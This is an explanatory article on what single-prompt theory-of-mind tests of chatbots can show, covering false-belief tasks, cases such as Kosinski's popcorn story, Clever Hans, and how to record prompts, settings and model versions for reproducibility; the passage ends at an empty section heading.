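# Testing chatbots for theory of mind with single prompts: what such tests show and what a sound test requires

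## Theory of mind, the tests for it, and how a chatbot answers them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, and to predict from this what they will do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who watches a woman search her purse and concludes that she wants her phone and thinks it is in the purse. Psychologists test this ability mostly in young children, with short stories that end in a question about what a character thinks or will do.

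Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text, so anyone can type one of these stories into a chat window and check the answer. Many people have done so, and some have concluded from a correct answer that the chatbot reasons about other minds. How well the answer supports that conclusion depends on what psychologists designed the stories to detect and on how a chatbot produces its replies.

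### Where the term comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about a chimpanzee. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a belief or a purpose directly, and because a system of inferences about such states can be used to predict behaviour. The definition does not require an individual to be able to put the theory into words.

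Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, four thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer paused the tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah understood what the person wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it.

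Premack and Woodruff also set out two rival explanations. Sarah had spent her life reaching for and climbing on things, so she may simply have completed a familiar sequence. Alternatively, she may have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done, without considering what he knew. Premack and Woodruff accepted that they could not tell from this experiment which explanation was right, and proposed other experiments that might settle it.

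Researchers now use the term in two senses, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. It can mean that people attribute mental states to one another, or it can mean a particular account of how they do it. On that account, people hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to reason backwards from an action to a belief. One alternative is that people simulate the other person using their own decision-making. The classic tests record only answers, so they give direct evidence of the ability but only indirect evidence of the mechanism.

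### Why psychologists chose false beliefs

Philosophers commenting on the chimpanzee paper saw a way to tighten the test. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) summarises the argument, which it credits to Daniel Dennett and others. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees a second animal looking for food. When the second animal is right about where the chocolate is, the first can predict that it will go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what it believes. If the second animal wrongly believes that the chocolate is somewhere else, a prediction based on that belief will differ from one based on where the chocolate actually is.

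Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, made the related suggestion of letting the chimpanzee see someone turn the key while the actor is not looking, or sneak the box away behind a screen, and then finding out what she expects the actor to do.

In Salzburg, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner were separately developing the same design. Perner recalled in conversation with Apperly (2008), in *Oral History Interview*, that Wimmer had a grant to study how children understand stories, and that deception proved to be the interesting part of tales like *Hansel and Gretel*. To deceive someone is to give them a false belief. The two were about to run a study, or had already run something very similar, when they heard of the philosophers' proposal.

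### The standard tasks

In 1983, Wimmer and Perner published what psychologists now call the unexpected-transfer task. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

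Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 so that they could use it with autistic children, and theirs became the standard version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to her box. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, list the three questions that follow:

| Question | Right answer | What it checks |
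|---|---|---|
| Belief: where will Sally look for her marble? | The basket | Whether the child predicts from Sally's belief |
| Reality: where is the marble? | The box | Whether the child noticed the move |
| Memory: where was the marble in the beginning? | The basket | Whether the child remembers the start |

The reality question matters because a child who missed the move would also say "the basket" to the belief question, and would be right by accident. A child who understands beliefs could also get the belief question wrong after forgetting where Sally left the marble, which is why there is a memory question. Researchers often exclude children who fail these checks. A harder version of the test adds a question about a belief about a belief: where does Anne think Sally will look?

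The unexpected-contents task is also called the Smarties task, after the chocolate sweets sold in a cardboard tube. An experimenter shows a child the tube and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties, but the experimenter opens it to reveal pencils. The child then has to say what someone who has never looked inside will think the tube contains. In another version, the child has to say what he or she thought was inside before the tube was opened. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, notes that the task therefore measures both a grasp of another person's false belief and the tracking of a change in one's own. Wellman and colleagues found that the youngest children do about equally badly on both, which is odd if their only difficulty is imagining someone else's position. Testers later gave GPT-3.5 a written version of the task, describing a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on its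 label.

In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer used the task to test whether young children fail for simpler reasons, such as forgetting the facts, not knowing what such a tube normally holds, or misunderstanding the question. Younger three-year-olds failed even when they remembered the essential facts, and the researchers argue that the failure comes from a limit in the child's concepts.

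The faux pas test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1999, is meant for older test-takers. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes that Jill will get new ones. Four questions follow. The first two are whether somebody said something they should not have said, and what it was. The third checks a detail of the story. The fourth is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. To see the faux pas, a reader has to recognise both that Lisa did not know this and that her remark hurt Jill's feelings.

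### When children pass

Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better than chance. The odds of a right answer rose almost threefold with each year of age. Almost all the studies offered two possible answers, so a guessing child would score 50%. Children under about three and a half scored well below that because they made the same error, naming the place where the chocolate really was.

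Failure to follow the story does not explain this, because children answered 98% of the reality and memory questions correctly in the conditions that Wellman and colleagues analysed first.

In Wimmer and Perner's own study, the change came somewhat later, partly because they counted only children who were right on two stories. No three-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. The trend holds in every country studied, though the age varies. Claims that infants understand false beliefs are still disputed, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is doubtful that apes do.

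The meaning of the failures is less settled. Bloom and German argue that the task demands much besides theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that replaces the belief with a photograph, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes it, and asks what the picture shows. Nobody in that version has a false belief. Bloom and German conclude that passing the false-belief task reveals much about a child's understanding of minds, but that failing it need not reveal much.

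The second half of that conclusion assumes that the child had no easier way to reach the right answer, and a later experiment casts some doubt on this. Neuroscience News, in *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, reported that a team led by William Fabricius added a third box to Maxi's story. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one stays empty. Young children said Maxi would look in the blue box half the time and the red box half the time, as one would expect if they reasoned that he didn't see the move and so would look in the wrong place, without working out what he believed. With only two boxes, the same reasoning always gives the right answer. The researchers concluded that children don't really understand false beliefs until they are six or seven. That is a minority view, but the experiment shows that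 a small change to a story can distinguish between two ways of reasoning that give the same answer in the standard version.

### From dolls to text

Children mostly watch these stories instead of reading them. Wimmer and Perner acted theirs out with dolls and matchboxes, as PsyBlog recounts. Wellman and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the main character was a doll, a puppet, a picture, a person on video or a real person. All of these put a scene in front of the child, so the finding does not cover written text. The child can see that Sally has gone and that the basket is opaque, and can answer by pointing.

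A chatbot given a typed story has only the text, so it must use general knowledge of rooms and boxes to fill in whatever the writer leaves out, such as whether Sally could see the box from the doorway. Text is easier in other ways, because no real marble is in view to tempt the answerer. The whole story also normally remains available to the model while it replies, so the memory question does little to test memory. Staging affects children's answers. The odds of a right answer roughly doubled with the more helpful version of some features, such as whether the child took part in the switch and whether the object was still there when the question was asked. A chatbot's score on a typed story is therefore not directly comparable with a four-year-old's score on a puppet show. Strachan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and models the same written items.

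### How the reply comes about

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the text so far is "Sally will look for her marble in the", and that at temperature 1 the model gives "basket" 80% and "box" 20%. At temperature 0.5, "basket" rises to roughly 94%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen almost every time. At temperature 1, this imaginary model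 passes the test four times in five, so someone who tries it once sees either a pass or a failure and can't tell how likely the other result was. An early draw also affects the rest of the reply, because the model continues from text that now includes it. If it draws "box", it may well go on to justify that answer.

Testers collect answers in several ways, and the choice affects the score.

Testers can avoid the randomness of sampled answers by comparing the probabilities the chatbot assigns to possible answers. To do this, Shapira and colleagues rewrote questions as unfinished sentences, so that "Where does Oliver think that Emma searches for the grapes?" became "Oliver thinks that Emma searches for the grapes in the". The tester then compares the probabilities of the candidate endings. This method works only where the developer makes the probabilities available.

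Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they show the model the right answer among a few options, and with two options, random guessing would score 50% on average.

Chatbots ordinarily answer users in free text, so someone has to decide which answers count as correct. When Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether characters like Lisa knew the awkward fact, the models mostly replied that the story did not make it clear. The scoring rules counted that as an error, although only 2 of 349 responses said that the character did know. When the researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the character knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time, which suggests that its low score came largely from caution about committing to an answer.

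The tester can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, a method called chain of thought. The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning without being told to. Shapira and colleagues compared formats on 400 questions from two sets, one about everyday social situations (SocialIQa) and one of computer-generated stories on the Sally-Anne pattern (ToMi). On the social questions, an older GPT-3 model scored 55% by probabilities, 60% by multiple choice and 68% with written reasoning. GPT-4 fell from 79% by multiple choice to 72% with written reasoning on the same questions, but on the Sally-Anne stories reasoning raised its score from 70% to 73%. These scores come from 2023 models and are out of date, but the differences came from the format alone, and written reasoning raised some scores and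 lowered others.

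## How one prompt becomes a claim about a machine's mind

In a single-prompt probe, someone gives a chatbot one hand-written test story, or a handful of them, and offers its answers as evidence of an ability. Some prominent researchers have done this, and their conclusions reached journals and newspapers.

### The popcorn and the cat

The best-known case began as a larger study. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, the Stanford psychologist Kosinski (2023) gave false-belief tasks to nine language models. He discussed two of the stories used in these tasks at length, along with the answers from GPT-3.5, the newest of the nine models.

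In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside, and she reads the label. This is a written version of the Smarties task with different contents. The other story follows the Sally-Anne pattern. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back and doesn't know what happened while he was away.

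For each story, Kosinski compared the probabilities of the next word in three unfinished sentences, and reset the model each time so that no answer could influence another.

| Story | Unfinished sentence | Probability of the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | She can clearly see that it is full of … | popcorn 100%, chocolate 0% |
| Popcorn | She believes that the bag is full of … | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% |
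| Popcorn | She loves eating … | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% |
| Cat | The cat jumps out of the … | box 100%, basket 0% |
| Cat | John thinks that the cat is in the … | basket 98%, box 0% |
| Cat | He will look for the cat in the … | basket 98%, box 0% |

Kosinski added the sentence about what Sam loves eating because he thought that mentioning a belief, as the more direct sentence did, might suggest that the belief was wrong. The result for the added sentence was less decisive. He had set the temperature to zero, so GPT-3.5 wrote "chocolate" and added that Sam was in for a surprise. At temperature 1, it would have written "popcorn" about one time in seven.

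Kosinski also gave the model the stories one sentence at a time. After the popcorn story had mentioned the label and said that Sam had never seen the bag, the model rated "chocolate" and "popcorn" about equally likely as things she might love eating. Once the story said that she could not see inside, the probability of "chocolate" rose to about 80%, and when she opened the bag it fell to roughly zero. He also lengthened the cat story so that Mark first moved the cat while John was watching. The probability that John would look in the basket dropped from 80% to 10%, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply named the place where John himself had last put the cat.

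Kosinski wrote that in humans, answers like these would count as evidence of an ability to attribute mental states and to predict what people do because of them. Overall, he concluded more cautiously that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged in language models as their language skills improved, without anyone designing it.

That conclusion rested on 40 new tasks, 20 of each kind, written by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis. Each task had a second version with the right and wrong answers swapped, such as a bag of chocolate with "popcorn" on the label. A model solved a task only if it got all six questions right, three for each version. A model choosing at random between the two words would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing so. In the February 2023 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the 20 popcorn-type tasks and all 20 of the cat type. Kosinski reported this as 93%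 and compared it to the performance of nine-year-olds. In the March revision, he put the same model at 90%, the level of seven-year-olds.

Kosinski also tested whether the words alone, regardless of their order, were enough to produce the right answers. He shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times and asked the same three questions. GPT-3.5 got all three right for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories. Guessing between two words on each question would give 12.5%. The presence of certain words therefore does not explain the results, but a familiar plot still could, because shuffling also destroys the plot. Both stories also state the character's ignorance outright, whereas a child who watches Sally leave the room has to infer hers.

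The test stories spread more widely than the rules for scoring them. Hu and colleagues reprint the popcorn story, and *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, still retells it. Some accounts left out the caution in Kosinski's title. Whang (2023), in the New York Times article *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?*, gave the conclusion as "Machines have theory of mind" before turning to the critics. Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* repeated the comparisons with seven- and nine-year-olds.

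HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?* quotes Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems, as saying that language models can keep track of "variables and attributes in simple stories", and that calling this theory of mind is a vast over-interpretation. Her more modest reading and Kosinski's fit every number in the table equally well.

### Alice's glasses

An earlier case involved no scoring. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022), a vice president at Google Research, described his conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot then open mostly to researchers, raters and early testers. He told LaMDA about Alice, who takes off her glasses to read, puts them in the drawer of a coffee table, and forgets them when she leaves. Bob sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. Alice returns, flustered, and Bob says nothing. Agüera y Arcas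 asked where Alice would look first, and LaMDA replied that she would look in the drawer, but that Bob had hidden the glasses under a cushion.

In the longer draft he posted on Medium in December 2021, Agüera y Arcas introduced this exchange by saying that LaMDA must model Alice and Bob, "including what they know and don't know". That conclusion follows only if LaMDA had no other way to get the answer, the drawer.

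He was open about some of the limits. In a note to the essay, he called the exchanges anecdotal, though not atypical, and warned that LaMDA's replies were sometimes nonsensical. He didn't say how often, and most readers couldn't try the story themselves. He also explained that LaMDA drafted about twenty replies at each turn and that a filtering stage picked the one to show. The published answer was therefore the best of about twenty, in a conversation he had picked from an unknown number.

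Elsewhere in the essay he used a better test, a pair of similar prompts. He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA correctly took "it" to be the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to be the violin. The broken object comes second in one sentence and first in the other, so LaMDA could not have got both right by always picking the object in the same position. He did not pair the glasses story with a second version, such as one in which Alice watches through the doorway as Bob hides the glasses.

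In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (June 2022), Agüera y Arcas printed an unedited chat with LaMDA about three children at a kindergarten. A dandelion ends up crushed in Mateo's fist, and the chat covers why Lucy might feel slighted by this and why Ramesh might be pleased. Agüera y Arcas called the result "high order social modelling". This story is less likely to have been in LaMDA's training data than one that follows the Sally-Anne pattern. But it has no agreed right answer, so a reader can judge only whether the replies sound plausible.

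Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues made a stronger claim about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Hu and colleagues, Bubeck's group used tests inspired by the classic tasks and concluded that the model had "a very advanced theory of mind". Shapira and colleagues count ten examples behind this conclusion and call the evidence anecdotal. They also object that Kosinski generalised from 40 examples of a single aspect of theory of mind. It is fair to criticise both studies as narrow, but Kosinski's swapped versions and strict scoring make his 40 tasks a different sort of evidence from a few conversations.

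### The sceptics' examples

People who doubt that chatbots reason have also argued from hand-picked prompts. In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had "no idea what it's talking about". They put all 157 tests they had run for the article online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). The tests covered common sense in general, and most gave GPT-3 the start of a short story to continue.

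Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game handled well, without keeping a record. The list also includes near-duplicates, some rerun after a typing error.

Even so, the full list is much more useful than a selection, because it shows that an enthusiast could have written an equally long article about GPT-3's successes from the same material. Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the tests, tried nearly all the prompts at both temperature 0 and a higher temperature, so the list also shows how much the results depended on the settings. In one prompt, the dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table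 saw. At the higher temperature, it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

Readers can also dispute the scoring. In another story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued that the diner had to ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis scored this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but some readers might accept it. Because the prompts are public, other people can rerun them, as *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) did with a few, including the dinner party. But publishing the prompts doesn't correct for how they were selected, because nobody can recover the ones that AI Dungeon got right.

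Davis later used a much smaller set against Kosinski. Davis (2023), in *Tests of Awkward Questions*, wrote six stories in which he meant nobody to ask an awkward question. GPT-3.5 judged the question awkward in five of them. According to Davis, Kosinski had put the rate of such false alarms at 0.2. At that rate, the chance of at least five errors in six stories is

6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.0016.

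Davis inferred that his stories presumably differed from Kosinski's in some systematic way. If the rate of 0.2 was right, six stories were enough to show such a difference, but not to show whose stories were more typical.

### The same quarrel about animals

Alison Gopnik, one of the first psychologists to study theory of mind in children, told Whang that her field would not accept a claim about young children based on anecdotes, but that people seemed to be accepting such claims about ChatGPT. Psychologists learned to distrust anecdotes partly from an argument about animals.

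A screenshot of a chatbot's best answer has the same weakness as the stories about clever animals that fill much of George Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882). Many of the stories came from correspondents, and Romanes wanted a name behind every report, asked whether an unknown observer could have been mistaken, and looked for independent observations of the same kind. These rules help against false reports but do little about true reports of rare events. Edward Thorndike, who preferred to test cats and dogs in puzzle boxes, complained in 1898 that hundreds of dogs get lost and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, it immediately becomes a story.

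Conwy Lloyd Morgan was more concerned with how people interpreted what they saw. He watched his terrier Tony learn to open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Tony poked his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and he took about three weeks to do it without fumbling. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. He later added that the higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

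If the cat story is the only evidence, the canon favours Mitchell's reading over Kosinski's. But the canon is only a rule about which explanation to prefer for now, and the simpler one may turn out to be false.

The horse Clever Hans showed that an impressive and reliable performance can still mislead. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered questions about arithmetic and other subjects by tapping a hoof. He did so repeatedly, for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and in 1904 a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question Hans without knowing the answers, and the horse was nearly always wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly bent forward slightly when the tapping started and straightened a little when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped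 tapping when he saw them straighten.

A chatbot cannot see the tester, but the wording of a prompt can give away the answer. Shapira and colleagues, who named their paper after the horse Clever Hans, warn that a tester who guides a model through its reasoning may reveal the structure of the task.

Readers can also mistake a program's output for evidence of understanding. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Some people confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now call the habit of reading human understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, gave Whang an example that doesn't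 involve language, a 1944 film in which two triangles and a circle move about. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as people.

Shapira and colleagues think chatbots are especially likely to produce this effect, because their developers train them to write text that looks good to human readers. They say it could spoil a test when a cautious model offers reasons for several answers without settling on one. A reader who already has the right answer in mind will find it among them and may count the reply as a pass.

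### What a probe is good for

One correct answer is enough to refute the claim that a language model could never answer such a question correctly. That claim was worth refuting when Agüera y Arcas wrote, since researchers had found that several earlier models struggled with simple theory-of-mind tasks. One wrong answer can likewise refute the claim that a model always answers correctly. When Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt in which someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead.

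A chatbot may give a bad answer for reasons other than a missing ability. In *GPT-3*, Gwern (2020) ran many probes of that model by hand and found that the way the software splits text into tokens hurt its performance on a variety of tasks. He also described common mistakes people made in using it.

Probes are also useful for suggesting hypotheses. In Kosinski's longer cat story, the model's prediction changed depending on whether John was in the room, so the model may track who can see what. If it does, it should also answer correctly when John watches through a window, or when Mark phones to tell him about the move. A tester can write those stories to test this.

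How strongly a correct answer supports a claim of theory of mind depends on how often a model without that ability would give the same answer. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs gets a certain kind of story right 95% of the time, and a model that guesses between two containers gets it right 50% of the time. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that a model is tracking beliefs rather than guessing by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Correct answers on ten such stories multiply the odds by about 600.

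The rival explanation could instead be that the model uses a shortcut, meaning a way of reaching the right answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. It might always name the object's original location, for example, and be right on 90% of stories of this kind. One pass then multiplies the odds of belief-tracking over the shortcut by only 1.06, and ten passes by about 1.7. Passing more stories of the same kind soon makes guessing implausible but barely counts against the shortcut. For the same reason, Hans's long record of right answers was poor evidence that he could do arithmetic.

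### The five premises

Getting from "the chatbot answered that Sally will look in the basket" to "the chatbot can work out what people believe" takes five premises.

1. The answer was as reported. The tester has given the model, the settings, the exact prompt and the whole reply, and has not left out earlier attempts that went badly.
2. The model gives the answer reliably. It would do so again on most fresh attempts at the same prompt, unlike GPT-3 with the dining table.
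3. The story is typical. The model would do about as well on other stories that call for the same ability, including stories by somebody who expects it to fail. Davis's six stories are a reason to check this.
4. No shortcut or memory explains the answer. The model did not follow a familiar plot, pick up a cue in the wording, or repeat an answer it had met in training.
5. The test measures in machines what it measures in people. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test can usually do much else with other people's beliefs, and the claim about the chatbot borrows that background.

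Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, has proposed minimum standards that cover much the same ground. He asks for several generated answers, several test items, a range of prompts, evidence that the task is a valid measure of the ability, and a control condition that changes only the thing under study. His example of a control is the photograph version of the false-belief task. He doesn't list accurate reporting. Scientists usually take it for granted, but a screenshot of a chat gives little assurance of it.

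The premise about what the test measures is the hardest to check by running more tests of the same kind. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind says that psychological tests for humans rely on many assumptions "that may not hold for large language models".

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold. This limits what the probe can support, but the chatbot may still have the ability, and better evidence may show it.

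## Recording the answer and getting it again

Critics object that readers of a single-prompt test often can't check whether the tester reported everything that affected the answer, or whether the model would give the same answer again. One of these critics had the same difficulty.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rewrote Kosinski's stories in ways that should change the answer. In one version the popcorn bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 still wrongly favoured "chocolate" for both sentences about Sam's mental state. He later withdrew this for the sentence "She loves eating". As far as he could tell, his original prompt had contained two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". With one space, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. With two, it gave "chocolate"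 53% and "popcorn" 39%. (The correction prints "chocolate" beside both of the last two figures, but the 39% evidently belongs to "popcorn".)

If a tester looks only at the most likely word, the extra space turns a pass into a failure. The probabilities show a less dramatic change, because GPT-3.5 was undecided with either spacing. Ullman's other result for this story does not depend on the slip. With a single space, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believed was in the bag. A reader who copied the story from a web page would probably have missed the cause, since browsers normally show two spaces as one.

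### What to record

Testers reach a model through a chat app or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Either way, anyone checking the result needs seven things.

| What to record | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, saved as plain text | Whether a stray space or a hint in the wording produced the answer |
| The full model name, as requested and as returned with the answer | Which version answered |
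| The date, and the app or API used | Whether the provider has changed the model since |
| The settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length | Whether the answer was a lucky draw, or a length limit cut it short |
| The system prompt | Whether hidden instructions shaped the answer |
| The earlier conversation | Whether the tester had already given the solution away |
| Every run, including the failures | How often the model is right |

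The system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator puts before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. Its effect varies by model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers had versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus judge the same scientific papers. When they replaced the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted fell to 57%, but none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. The model version mattered more than the system prompt, as Opus 4.6 accepted 43 to 79 percentage points more of the papers than Opus 5.5 did under several instructions.

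Operators also change system prompts without warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on the social network X got a modified system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Earlier messages can affect the answer because the model continues from the whole conversation. A tester who discusses false beliefs with a chatbot and then types in the Sally-Anne story has given it a hint, and a screenshot of the last reply won't show that hint. Kosinski avoided this problem by resetting the model before each sentence, and Strachan and colleagues avoided it by giving each test in 15 separate sessions.

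### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Random sampling explains much of the variation between runs, but a hosted model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this happens because providers process many users' requests together, so the other requests in a batch affect the calculation, and because successive requests may go to different processors. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the routing can also introduce variation.

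Such small shifts change an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few questions on which a model's top two options are nearly tied. A model that assigns "basket" a 98% probability will answer "basket" practically every time. Long written reasoning is more likely to vary, because near-ties can occur at many points and one changed word affects everything after it.

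Several teams have measured the variation:

- In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct texts in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Two texts can differ in wording and still give the same answer.
- For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers twice gave four models 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems, always taking the likeliest token. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally in both directions.
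- In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero on 1,540 questions differed by at most 13 correct answers.

An average over many questions can therefore stay steady while single answers flip. A single-prompt probe has no such average to rely on.

Some models also ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which states that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. The author sent DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero and got the same correct answer by two different derivations. A tester who reports "temperature 0" for such a model is correctly reporting the setting requested, but the model sampled at its own default.

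### Changes behind a model's name

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave commercial models the same task three times in 13 months. The models had to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the September 2025 test, two of the four models tested had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, still had the same name. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

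Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. Providers can replace a model quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and from 8 October sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The GPT-4.1 result also shows why records matter. Facchini had saved the prompts, and the files from the two years were identical byte for byte, so a stray space could not explain the change. But in 2025 the program did not store the model name returned with each answer. Billing records later helped confirm the identity of the other three models. For GPT-4.1, only the old program code showed which version Facchini had requested. Facchini therefore treats version drift as an interpretation of the result, not an established cause.

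Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (particular models served by particular companies) and asked for a single token and its probabilities. The probabilities always fluctuated a little, so the researchers looked for large shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, but any of these could change the response when two answers were almost equally likely.

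A general model name is riskier than a dated one, because the provider can switch it to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one such name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. These studies did not test theory of mind, but a change of model could affect answers to false-belief stories too. The developer may also have trained the newer version on published test stories, so a later pass does not confirm an earlier one.

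For these reasons some researchers insist on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it. Frank (2023), in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, argued for the scientific value of accessible models. The advantage of open weights largely disappears when the tester rents the model from a hosting company, since 34 of the 37 changes suspected by Chauvin and colleagues affected open-weight models. Testers who run the model themselves must also record their software. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* left one model out of its comparison because that model had first been run on a different version of the software. A result from an open model also can't settle a claim about a closed chatbot.

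### A chatbot as an experimental subject

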